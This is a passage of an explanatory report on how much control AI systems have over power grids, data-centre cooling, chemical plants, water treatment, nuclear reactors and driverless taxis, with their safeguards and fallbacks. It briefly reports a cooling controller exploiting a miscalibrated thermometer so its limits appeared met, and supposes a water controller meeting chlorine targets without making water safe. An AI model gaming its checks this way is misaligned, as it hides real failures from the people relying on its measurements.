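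The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is also building a tool to catch errors in its electricity market. A conventional optimisation program chooses which power stations run and sets prices every few minutes. ERCOT found that most strange prices came from bad input data, and that its rule-based checks could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. The new tool combines machine learning with simple statistics, such as how many standard deviations a value lies from its average. Staff investigate whatever it flags, and ERCOT can fall back on the existing rules if the tool doesn't work.

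### Assistants for operators and engineers

Before a power line or power station is shut down for repair, someone has to check whether the rest of the grid can run without it. Staff at CAISO, California's grid operator, have traditionally done this by reading tables and free-text reports, often under time pressure. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot of OATI Genie at CAISO, an assistant that combines a language model with other machine learning and written rules. It extracts the key terms from a report, matches them with maps, live grid data and weather, and answers questions in ordinary language.

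The assistant only advises, but its mistakes could still cause an outage. Suppose one of the two lines supplying a town is out for repair. If the assistant summarizes a request to take out the other line without mentioning the repair, the operator may approve the request and cut off the town. Staff can go back to reading the reports themselves, as long as the operator hasn't reduced their number.

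Another group of tools speeds up engineering studies. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study how a new power station would affect its grid. It is working with Hitachi and Nvidia on software that it says could cut this time by up to 80 per cent. The operator made that estimate before the first pilots, which it expected in the winter of 2025–26. Applicants can still choose a conventional study, so the operator will be able to compare the two methods.

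Speed is also why operators are interested in AI for real-time studies. They want to know in advance whether the grid would survive the loss of any line. A grid with 5,000 lines has 5,000 single failures to check, but about 12.5 million pairs. ERCOT says its current calculation is so slow that it has to limit what it studies in real time, and that machine learning may let it study more. One method trains a neural network to imitate the slow calculation. The network can then screen many cases quickly, and the original program can check the ones it flags. The danger is that the network will pass a case it should have flagged, because nobody checks those cases again.

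ERCOT's white paper includes a table of 14 potential uses of AI. Thirteen would predict, detect or model something, and the other would speed up this calculation. None would have a model operate equipment. ERCOT also thinks language models could recommend emergency actions, such as disconnecting customers, but a person would act on the advice. It attributes its slow progress to three practical problems: much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, it has historically hired for power engineering rather than machine learning, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing.

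*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, describes similar uses in forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support for control-room staff. The German control-room pilots that Haufe described, in which the AI can read data but not change anything, also provide decision support. Some researchers aim for autonomous power systems as well. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) treats both decision support and autonomy as goals, and calls on grid operators to bring together the scattered work on them.

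### Entergy's closed loop

Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about letting AI optimise a grid autonomously, but they cite one success, at the utility Entergy Louisiana. Its system uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them in time. Stewart and colleagues report that the system has prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes of outage "by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems".

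This is weaker evidence of AI control than it sounds. Replacing a transformer before it fails is maintenance, and a crew does that work, so the model doesn't control the equipment directly. Automatic rerouting is closed-loop control, but utilities already have switching schemes that do it by fixed rules. The study doesn't establish whether a learned model chose the switches at Entergy or only predicted the failures.

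The numbers also depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If crews replace 536 suspect transformers, nobody can observe how many would have failed. The study's sources for the case are a page on the company's website and a trade article. Entergy may well have improved its service, but an outsider can't tell how much AI contributed to the improvement, or whether it contributed at all.

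### Batteries

Vendors such as Fluence and Dexter Energy sell AI software that plans when a grid battery should charge and discharge. Generators now also use AI to bid power into the market, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026).

The learned part is typically the price forecast. Given the forecast, choosing when to charge is a standard optimisation problem. Ignoring losses, the program picks the charging power *c* and discharging power *d* in each hour to maximise

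Σ (forecast price) × (d − c)

while keeping both within the battery's power rating and the stored energy between empty and full. Suppose a 10 MW battery can store 20 MWh, and the forecast is $20 per megawatt-hour overnight and $100 in the evening. The program charges for two hours at night and discharges for two in the evening, for a profit of $1,600. If the evening price turns out to be $15, the owner loses $100 instead. The forecast was badly wrong, but the battery never left its limits.

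Developers could replace both steps with one learned controller that turns market data directly into charging commands, an approach researchers have studied using reinforcement learning. The engineer would then have no separate forecast to check and no written objective to read, although the battery's limits could stay the same.

Several conventional safeguards limit either kind of software. The grid operator's optimisation program decides which bids to accept, so a bid alone doesn't move power. The battery's control electronics normally disconnect it if cells get too hot or too full. If the owner switches the AI off, the battery can follow a fixed daily schedule or stand idle. Governors and reserves can easily handle a single small battery that misbehaves.

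The grid can still run short of power if the battery is empty when operators need it. This may happen if a forecast misses an evening shortage and the software sells all the stored energy in the afternoon. According to Mondaq, generators that have promised to be available face penalties if an AI bidding strategy makes them fail to deliver during a shortage. The penalties give owners a reason to keep some energy back, but they don't guarantee that the battery will be charged. Texas's forecasts of battery charge help the grid operator's staff plan for this by showing how much energy they can count on.

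### Flexible demand

Software can also balance the grid by changing how much electricity customers use, for example by turning down air conditioners when demand peaks. Stewart and colleagues list Kraken products in this category, which use AI to learn customers' behaviour and control smart devices accordingly.

Such a system mostly has to learn how people will react. Suppose a company can signal 100,000 air conditioners and each would save 1 kW. If 60 per cent of customers leave the new setting alone, demand falls by 60 MW. If only 40 per cent do so on a very hot evening, demand falls by 40 MW and the other 20 MW has to come from elsewhere. A learned model can estimate the response from past events. Choosing which homes to signal to reach the target with the least inconvenience is again ordinary optimisation.

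Nobody approves each change. The usual limits are the temperature range the customer has accepted and the customer's ability to override the setting. If the central software stops sending commands, an ordinary thermostat can keep working by itself. This is a good fallback for the household, but demand on the grid then returns, perhaps all at once, and the operator needs another way to cover it.

Stewart and colleagues also consider the effects of false readings. In one scenario, spoofed thermostat data produces disjointed reductions in demand, so the grid could receive less help than the operator had planned on.

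### Voltage on local networks

American utilities generally try to keep voltage within 5 per cent of its nominal value. Rooftop solar panels make this harder because they send power back along lines that utilities built to carry it outwards. To a good approximation, the voltage rise along a line is

(R·P + X·Q) ÷ V

where *V* is the voltage, *P* the power sent along the line and *R* its resistance. *Q* is reactive power, which swings back and forth between equipment without doing useful work, and *X* is how strongly the line responds to it. If ten homes at the end of a 240-volt line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms each export 5 kW, and no reactive power flows, the voltage rises by about 21 volts, or almost 9 per cent.

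Conventional regulators correct this by following a rule. When the voltage at one point stays outside a set band for long enough, the regulator steps it up or down. Solar inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid, can help by changing *Q*. But their adjustments affect neighbouring homes, so devices that each follow a local rule can work against one another. Stewart and colleagues give coordinating these devices as an example of what AI can do.

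But they don't document a utility that lets it do so. They report that the meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform with more than 13 million connected devices, and they list voltage optimisation as a potential use. The 13 million figure is the number of devices connected to the platform, not the number that AI controls.

Voltage control would be a fairly safe place to start. A learned controller could choose set points for the regulators and inverters, while each device rejected any setting outside its permitted band. If the controller failed, the devices would return to their local rules and the network would still work, but less efficiently. Stewart and colleagues describe a related design in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it before it is carried out.

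The study also lists a much riskier use, autonomous grid control, in which AI changes the settings of protective equipment and responds to disturbances by itself. Its only commercial example is a product from Google's Tapestry project, for which it cites the project's general web page. That isn't enough to show that any utility has given AI this authority.

### How bad a failure would be

Stewart and colleagues also ranked AI uses by how much harm a failure could do. They started from the software-security organisation OWASP's list of ten kinds of attack on machine learning, such as false inputs and corrupted training data. For each use, they considered how each attack could affect safety, equipment, privacy, costs, and the size and length of outages. They separately ranked the harm from not using AI.

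| Use | Harm if the AI fails | Harm from going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these rankings, AI fault detection is worth having despite the danger, because slow detection also hurts people. Autonomous control looks like it has the worst balance of benefit and risk of the three. That is consistent with 2024, when companies told NERC they had made much more progress with forecasts than with switching orders.

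The rankings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and they cover only how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. The authors warn that the same use can be moderate at one utility and high at another. The appendices also contain mistakes. The cybersecurity row, for example, describes attacks on thermostats. The rankings are useful for deciding where to look first, but they can't be used to determine whether a particular system is safe enough.

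The paper's advice on how much authority to give AI follows from the rankings. According to the paper, AI can write customers' outage messages by itself, but AI that controls a transmission breaker should have human supervision. It recommends that a utility first run the AI in "shadow mode", comparing its suggestions with people's decisions without acting on them. The utility should next have people approve the AI's actions, and only then let the AI act without approval for specific functions. It should keep an off-switch and a fallback throughout.

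The paper suggests that a utility might let an AI system act without human approval once, for example, 99 per cent of its recommendations have proved correct. At that rate, a controller that makes one decision a minute would still make about 14 wrong decisions a day. The paper recommends a simple rule-based checker, which could catch many of them, but also suggests relaxing such checks as trust grows. That would weaken protection against unusual errors, which may never have arisen during months of good performance.

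### Why outsiders can't count deployments

No public register lists which models utilities run or what those models are allowed to do. One reason is that much of the AI comes built into other products. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own models from those that buy software or field devices already containing AI. Smaller utilities often can't test tools or negotiate with vendors as large ones can, and some may adopt AI through a software update without deciding to.

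Companies' wording also makes it hard to tell what has been deployed. ERCOT lists its price-anomaly tool among implementations it has "already deployed", but then says the tool is still in development and that staff use the old rules. A survey might count this as a deployment or a trial, depending on who answered it. Vendors have reason to describe trials as successes, and utilities have reason to keep quiet about systems that attackers might target.

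On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. Officials called the order one of the first efforts of its kind in the country, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported that the regulators see the use of AI to manage utilities as a new risk to critical infrastructure. The reports must cover how utilities use AI and what type it is, such as machine learning or generative AI. Known uses include inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. The first reports are due within 60 days of the order, around the middle of November 2026. National Grid, one of the utilities, has said it will provide the inventory of its AI use.

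In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer advocate petitioned the utility regulator for a similar review, which would cover electricity, gas and water. They cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want utilities to report the full scope of their AI systems (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*). Tong says his office knows that utilities use AI but that the extent isn't public. The petition also asks for the level of human oversight of each system and for information on outside vendors (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). Arizona's regulator had already asked utilities about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning (Mondaq).

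Of these questions, Connecticut's about human oversight comes closest to showing which models control anything. But reports from utilities may miss the batteries and appliance programs that other companies run, where AI is most likely to act without approval. The American inquiries also don't show how grids use AI in Europe or China.

For batteries, flexible demand and voltage control, the table gives the fallback that the equipment would ordinarily provide, since no operator has reported one.

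| Use | Stage | Authority level | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | In production at many companies | Advises, though dispatch software may use the forecast directly | Older statistical forecasts; reserves |
| Forecasts of battery charge in Texas | In use | Advises | Live readings and staff judgement |
| Finding price errors in Texas | In development | Advises | Existing rule-based checks |
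| Predicting equipment failure | In use | Advises | Scheduled inspection and replacement |
| Wildfire detection | In use | Advises; may cut power in some designs | Patrols and ordinary protective equipment |
| Reading outage reports in California | Pilot in 2025 | Advises | Staff read the reports |
| Connection studies in the central US | Pilots planned for winter 2025–26 | Advises | Conventional studies |
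| Writing switching orders | No further than testing in NERC's 2024 survey | Advises or acts on approval | Staff write them |
| Battery bidding and dispatch | Commercial products | Acts within limits | Fixed schedule, or the battery stands idle |
| Flexible demand | Commercial products | Acts within limits | Thermostats run by themselves |
| Local voltage control | Research; potential use of new meters | Would act within limits | Each device's local rule |
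| Autonomous protection | No confirmed deployment | Would act alone | Conventional relays |

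## What AI controls in industrial plants, water systems and nuclear power

The best evidence that AI can control equipment within hard limits comes from cooling systems and chemical plants. In several of these, a learned controller has changed settings or moved valves for weeks or months without a person approving each action. Nearly all the results come from the companies that built or used the controllers, and some of those companies sell them. But the companies describe the limits and fallbacks in enough detail to show how the systems work.

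### Google's data centres

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a data centre uses additional electricity to remove that heat. In the mid-2010s Google began using machine learning from DeepMind, its AI company, to recommend settings for fans and other cooling equipment. Google (2016) reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

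*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's operators complained about the effort and supervision needed to apply the AI's recommendations, and asked whether they could get the savings without that work. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Google's advisory stage therefore ended partly because acting on good advice was tedious. Anyone who wants to limit AI to advice elsewhere has to expect the same pressure to let it take control.

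The direct controller repeats four steps every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that break its safety constraints or whose effects it can't predict with confidence. From the rest, it picks the one that should use the least energy.
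4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a separate set of constraints, and only then applies them.

The AI runs in the cloud and the last check runs on site, so the check still works if the cloud software has a bug. If the AI breaks a safety constraint anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the site to its older rules.

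At launch, the direct controller used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later, the saving was about 30 per cent. Google had kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The 30 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 40 per cent, which was a best case rather than an average. Because the savings were measured against a historical baseline, they would also include the effect of any other improvement over the same period, such as better maintenance.

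Cutting a data centre's cooling energy by a given percentage cuts its total electricity use by a much smaller percentage. According to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), the average data centre draws 1.52 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers. Even if cooling used all of the extra 0.52, cutting it by 30 per cent would reduce the total by only about 10 per cent. Jim Gao and two colleagues founded Phaidra in 2019 to take the approach to other operators. The company's web page *Built on operational expertise* describes the Google result as an "up to 40% energy reduction" in an already efficient facility, which a customer could easily mistake for a cut in the whole facility's electricity use.

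### Trials in two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind later tested a similar algorithm with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller, BCOOLER, chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

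Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each possible choice over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but started from different random numbers, so engineers could treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. BCOOLER considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time. It kept a combination only if, for every measurement with an upper limit,

m + s ≤ L

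where *m* is the networks' average prediction, *s* is how widely their predictions spread (the standard deviation) and *L* is the limit. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. The combination passes if the spread is 0.2°F but fails if it is 0.6°F.

BCOOLER normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. But 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times on a day when it was in control, it favoured promising settings whose effects were less certain, to learn from the results.

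The engineers gave BCOOLER 59 constraints on its own settings, which it could always obey, and 24 on measurements such as water temperature, which it could only predict. The constraints were hard to write down because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times they ruled out things that the old controller did routinely, and the engineers had to relax them. The case for AI control within hard limits depends on people getting the limits right, which took months even for air conditioning.

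The building's rule-based controller ran by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let BCOOLER take over. Control went back to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much or failed to produce an action, and a person had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

The networks in early versions also ignored the settings, a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed because they still predicted energy use well. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the weather and the demand for cooling explained most of the historical data. A model that ignores the settings can't be used to choose them, even if its forecasts are accurate. The engineers found the problem by checking the predictions against relationships they already knew, such as the waste from running too many chillers when demand is low. They eventually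 trained BCOOLER only on data from its own time in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

This well-known example of AI control was partly conventional automation, because hand-written rules, rather than the neural networks, decided how many chillers to run. The engineers used rules for this decision because the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead, and they didn't let the chillers switch on or off more than once every two hours, to protect the equipment.

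BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. These savings are smaller than Google's but better established. The two controllers alternated daily, and the engineers compared hours with similar weather and demand, leaving out the first two hours after each changeover. They had also tuned Trane's controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

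The savings shrank when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the controller has few options when equipment is running near full capacity. The average saving is therefore a poor guide to how much a learned controller would help when a system is under strain.

BCOOLER also learned to work around a badly calibrated thermometer. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. BCOOLER learned that setting the chiller to 47°F saved energy and still met the limit. But if the supply thermometer was the one that had drifted, the water was 2°F too warm even though every constraint appeared to be met. In an office the result is a slightly warm room, but a chemical reactor would need a protection system with its own sensor.

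*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google's system may be predictive control, in which a program uses a model to compare possible actions. The distinction makes little difference to safety, because in either case the actions depend on networks that engineers fitted to data, and the safeguards are the same.

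Most data-centre operators are still wary of handing control to AI. In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, over 70 per cent said they would trust AI to analyse sensor data or predict maintenance, according to IEEE Spectrum. In Uptime's 2026 survey, only 31 per cent trusted AI to control equipment settings, and 16 per cent were comfortable with automated configuration changes, according to Dubie in Network World. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings at one site may not predict savings at another well.

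Few operators have tried AI made for data centres, and the Uptime Institute says those that have are reluctant to share their results with competitors. Companies have even less reason to publish a failed trial. The published cases therefore show that learned controllers can work, but not how often they do.

### A chemical plant in Japan

In the building trials, BCOOLER mostly chose set points for ordinary controllers to reach. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has let a learned controller move valves directly. The valves are at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi that used to belong to the chemical company JSR. They regulate a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

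The column is hard to control because butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it. If the liquid level fluctuates, the product may be impure. Operators also want to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and a sudden rain shower can upset the balance. Conventional controllers hadn't been able to manage the column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. The AI was therefore measured against manual control, whereas BCOOLER had been measured against an automatic controller.

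Yokogawa (2022) says the companies first built a simulator from the plant's design information and used reinforcement learning to train a controller in it. They then fed the controller past operating data to see what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account of the project, adds that operators entered the AI's valve settings by hand at this stage. After these tests, the companies gave the AI direct control for 35 days in January and February 2022.

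The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Staff could also stop the AI and return to normal operation. According to Yokogawa, the AI needed essentially no human intervention. But during the trial, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. This is a weakness in the fallback, since operators who think they need permission may stop the AI too late.

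The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. According to the later account, the controller is a routine part of operations and keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target. Staff hope to reduce that to about 2 per cent.

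The vendor and its customer reported these figures, and the steam saving is relative to the plant's earlier consumption. Nobody alternated the AI with human operators under similar conditions, as the building trials did with their two controllers, so some of the saving could be due to other changes. The saving also applies to one column, not the whole plant.

Yokogawa's accounts also seem to conflict. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. In the later account, it said a new version of the model, revised using data from the trial, started work after the shutdown in early 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the claim that the controller could handle the modified plant without being revised is much weaker.

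Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several coordinated learned controllers were running a larger process, the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. The unit washes natural gas with a liquid called an amine, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Yokogawa calls the controllers "AI agents", but they were trained with the same reinforcement-learning method as the Yokkaichi controller and are not language-model agents.

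The companies introduced the controllers in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, and about 5 per cent less electricity. Yokogawa said in October 2025 that a detailed evaluation was still under way. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so Fadhili is a more demanding test than an office building, and a long safe record there would be stronger evidence.

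### Yggdrasil and the meaning of "autonomous"

Yggdrasil, Norway's largest current oil and gas development, shows how broadly the term "autonomous operation" can be used. The oil company Aker BP is building three platforms more than 150 kilometres offshore. Two will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third unstaffed some of the time. An article in the trade magazine POWER describes the plans. Its author, Gerhard Koch, is a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems.

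People will operate Yggdrasil from a control room in Stavanger, where they will watch the readings and send commands. This part of the plan moves the operators ashore but doesn't replace them with an autonomous system.

The project also aims for "one-button start-up". A platform's pumps and compressors have to be started in a precise order, and Koch writes that a single mistake can mean a week of lost production. Koch presents AI as bringing one-button start-up closer, but conventional automation can also run a sequence like this. A program might open a valve, wait until the pressure reaches a preset value, start a pump, and stop if any step takes too long. One-button start-up alone therefore wouldn't be evidence that a learned system was in control.

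AI's planned role is mostly to advise staff by flagging anomalies, ranking actions by priority and drafting shift plans. Koch says that people should keep final authority in industrial AI systems and that full autonomy is still a "long-term vision". He also warns that software that gives a slightly different answer each time is a risk in a process plant. His caution is worth taking seriously because it comes from a supplier with an interest in selling AI.

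Aker BP plans to start production in 2027, so Yggdrasil has no operating record yet. Once it has one, people will need to know who or what made each decision. A year without accidents would be evidence for remote operation if people in Stavanger gave the commands, and for conventional automation if fixed sequences controlled most operations. Unstaffed platforms keep people away from explosions and helicopter flights, but nobody is there to turn a valve by hand if the link to shore fails.

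### Water and wastewater

Wastewater treatment resembles the successful cases. Many plants blow air into tanks so bacteria can break down sewage and remove ammonia. The blowers use a lot of electricity. A conventional controller adjusts them to hold the oxygen in the water at a set point, such as 2 milligrams per litre. A learned controller could lower the set point when it predicts that little ammonia will arrive, and raise it before the morning peak.

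The conventional controller could reject any set point below 1 or above 3 milligrams per litre, and return to 2 if the AI failed. Sensors can measure the oxygen, the ammonia in the treated water and the electricity used. Water stays in a 10,000 cubic metre tank that receives 1,000 cubic metres an hour for an average of ten hours, so operators would usually have time to notice a mistake.

It would be harder to prove that the AI saved energy. In the building trials, excluding the two hours after each changeover was enough to separate the two controllers' effects. Bacteria in sewage can take weeks to adjust, so a controller that supplied too little air might look efficient at first, with the damage appearing only after the other controller had taken over. A fair comparison would need to run each controller for much longer at a time, or run both side by side in similar tanks. It would also have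 to allow for rain, which dilutes the sewage.

Control errors are more dangerous in drinking water treatment than in wastewater treatment. Operators have to add enough disinfectant to kill germs. A standard laboratory culture takes about a day to show whether bacteria have survived, so a controller that saved chemicals by using slightly too little could appear to work until people had drunk the water. Engineers use quicker measurements, such as the chlorine left in the water, but a learned controller could find ways to meet those targets without making the water safe. A minimum dose that the AI cannot change would be a more important safeguard here than in a wastewater tank.

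### Nuclear power

At a nuclear plant, searching documents and predicting maintenance are very different from controlling the reactor. A language model can help an engineer find a procedure among thousands of pages, and the engineer can check the original. A model that predicts when a pump will wear out is like the transformer model at Entergy, because a crew still inspects or replaces the equipment. These tools can do harm if staff trust a wrong answer, but they don't move the control rods, so their success would be almost no evidence that AI could run the reactor.

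Research on autonomous control is largely about small reactors, where the economic case is stronger. If a 1,000 MW reactor and a 10 MW reactor each need ten people on duty, the small one needs 100 times as much labour per unit of electricity. Its owner has a strong reason to run it with fewer operators, or to supervise several reactors from one place. Conventional automation could also make much of this possible, so a reactor with few staff does not necessarily have a learned controller.

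Reactors meet some of the conditions that helped in Yokkaichi. Operators can measure power, temperature and pressure, and a separate protection system can shut the reactor down. But the reactor still needs cooling to stay safe after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, about 6 per cent of full power at first and around 1 per cent a few hours later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, 1 per cent is 30 MW.

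Some small reactors are designed to remove this heat without pumps or operators. If that works, it protects against a bad controller, whether or not it uses machine learning. The case for letting AI control such a reactor would then depend mostly on the reactor's physics and protection system, and much less on the quality of the AI. Nuclear regulators would have to accept that case before AI could control the reactor.

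### What the successes share

The cooling systems and chemical processes suit learned control for similar reasons. They change slowly enough for a controller to act every few minutes, or for operators to intervene. Energy use, temperature and liquid level are easy to measure, so poor control is soon visible in the data. Fixed limits keep the AI close to conditions that engineers understand. The plant can return to its older controls or to manual operation and lose little more than efficiency. Where a failure could be dangerous, separate equipment protects the plant whatever the AI does.

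A national grid has some of these features. Operators can measure frequency, cost and power flows very well, and the grid has separate protection, although some of its relays work by disconnecting customers. It is harder to measure how well a grid would survive a failure that hasn't happened yet, so a controller that saved money by keeping less power in reserve would look good until such a failure happened.

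The grid differs from the successful cases mainly because its physics is fast and it has no harmless fallback. A controller that acted every five minutes, like Google's, would be far too slow to help governors stop a fall in frequency. If an AI were fast enough, operators could not simply switch it off and then work out what to do next. Slower tasks, such as choosing set points for local voltage equipment, are much closer to the successful cases.

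Training an AI on a live power grid would also be harder. BCOOLER could try 14 uncertain settings a day because the worst likely result was an uncomfortable building. No grid operator could risk a blackout to improve a model, so the AI would have to learn about emergencies mostly in simulation, as the controller in Yokkaichi learned to run its column. A simulator contains only the failures its builders thought of, and large blackouts often involve combinations of failures that nobody expected.

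## What AI controls in transport, telecommunications and finance

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of learned systems making safety-critical decisions without a person approving each one. A taxi has to react within a fraction of a second and a mistake can kill someone, whereas a controller in a cooling plant or distillation column has minutes to act and a mistake usually wastes a little energy. Machines also act without human approval in the rest of transport, in telephone networks and in financial markets, but many of them follow rules that engineers wrote.

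### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Machine-learning models interpret data from each car's cameras, radar and laser sensors, predict what other road users will do, and help choose the car's path. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the first 127 million of those miles, up to September 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and human crashes from 2023 state records for the same four counties, which contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It counts every crash a vehicle was involved in, whoever was at fault.

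| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77 to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80 to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78 to 100% lower |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) expresses the result in the first row as 359 fewer injury crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 80 and human drivers would have had about 440.

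The study's main innovation was to match the human drivers to Waymo's cars by hour as well as by place. People crash much more often late at night, and Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population of drivers, depending on the outcome. The matching therefore makes Waymo look better, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be 69 to 75 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

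The researchers work for Waymo, so independent confirmation matters. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started from the same federal reports, but companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which a private driver would never mention to the police. The IIHS researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 with the automation engaged, only 22 per cent met that test, and 64 of them involved a Waymo car with no driver, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

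Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could, allowing for chance, be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The comparison also somewhat understates Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted Waymo crashes that should have been reported but only human crashes that were reported. About half of all human crashes are never reported to the police.

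Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, which assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. If every human crash had been reported to the police, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate there only 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers, compared with 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction in the three cities. Unlike Waymo's figure, the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are often riskier. Streetsblog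 USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but from a small sample.

Both sources suggest that the safety gain comes mainly from avoiding crashes that a careful driver can prevent. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 72. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

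Waymo's safety record has also been fairly stable as its fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study by Waymo researchers that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 per cent over 38 times the distance, although Waymo has refined its methods since then.

Several limits apply to these results:

- They cover ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities that get hardly any snow.
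- They don't establish how often the cars kill people. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.
- The comparison group is everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober professional would be harder to beat, but nobody publishes the mileage that such a comparison would need.
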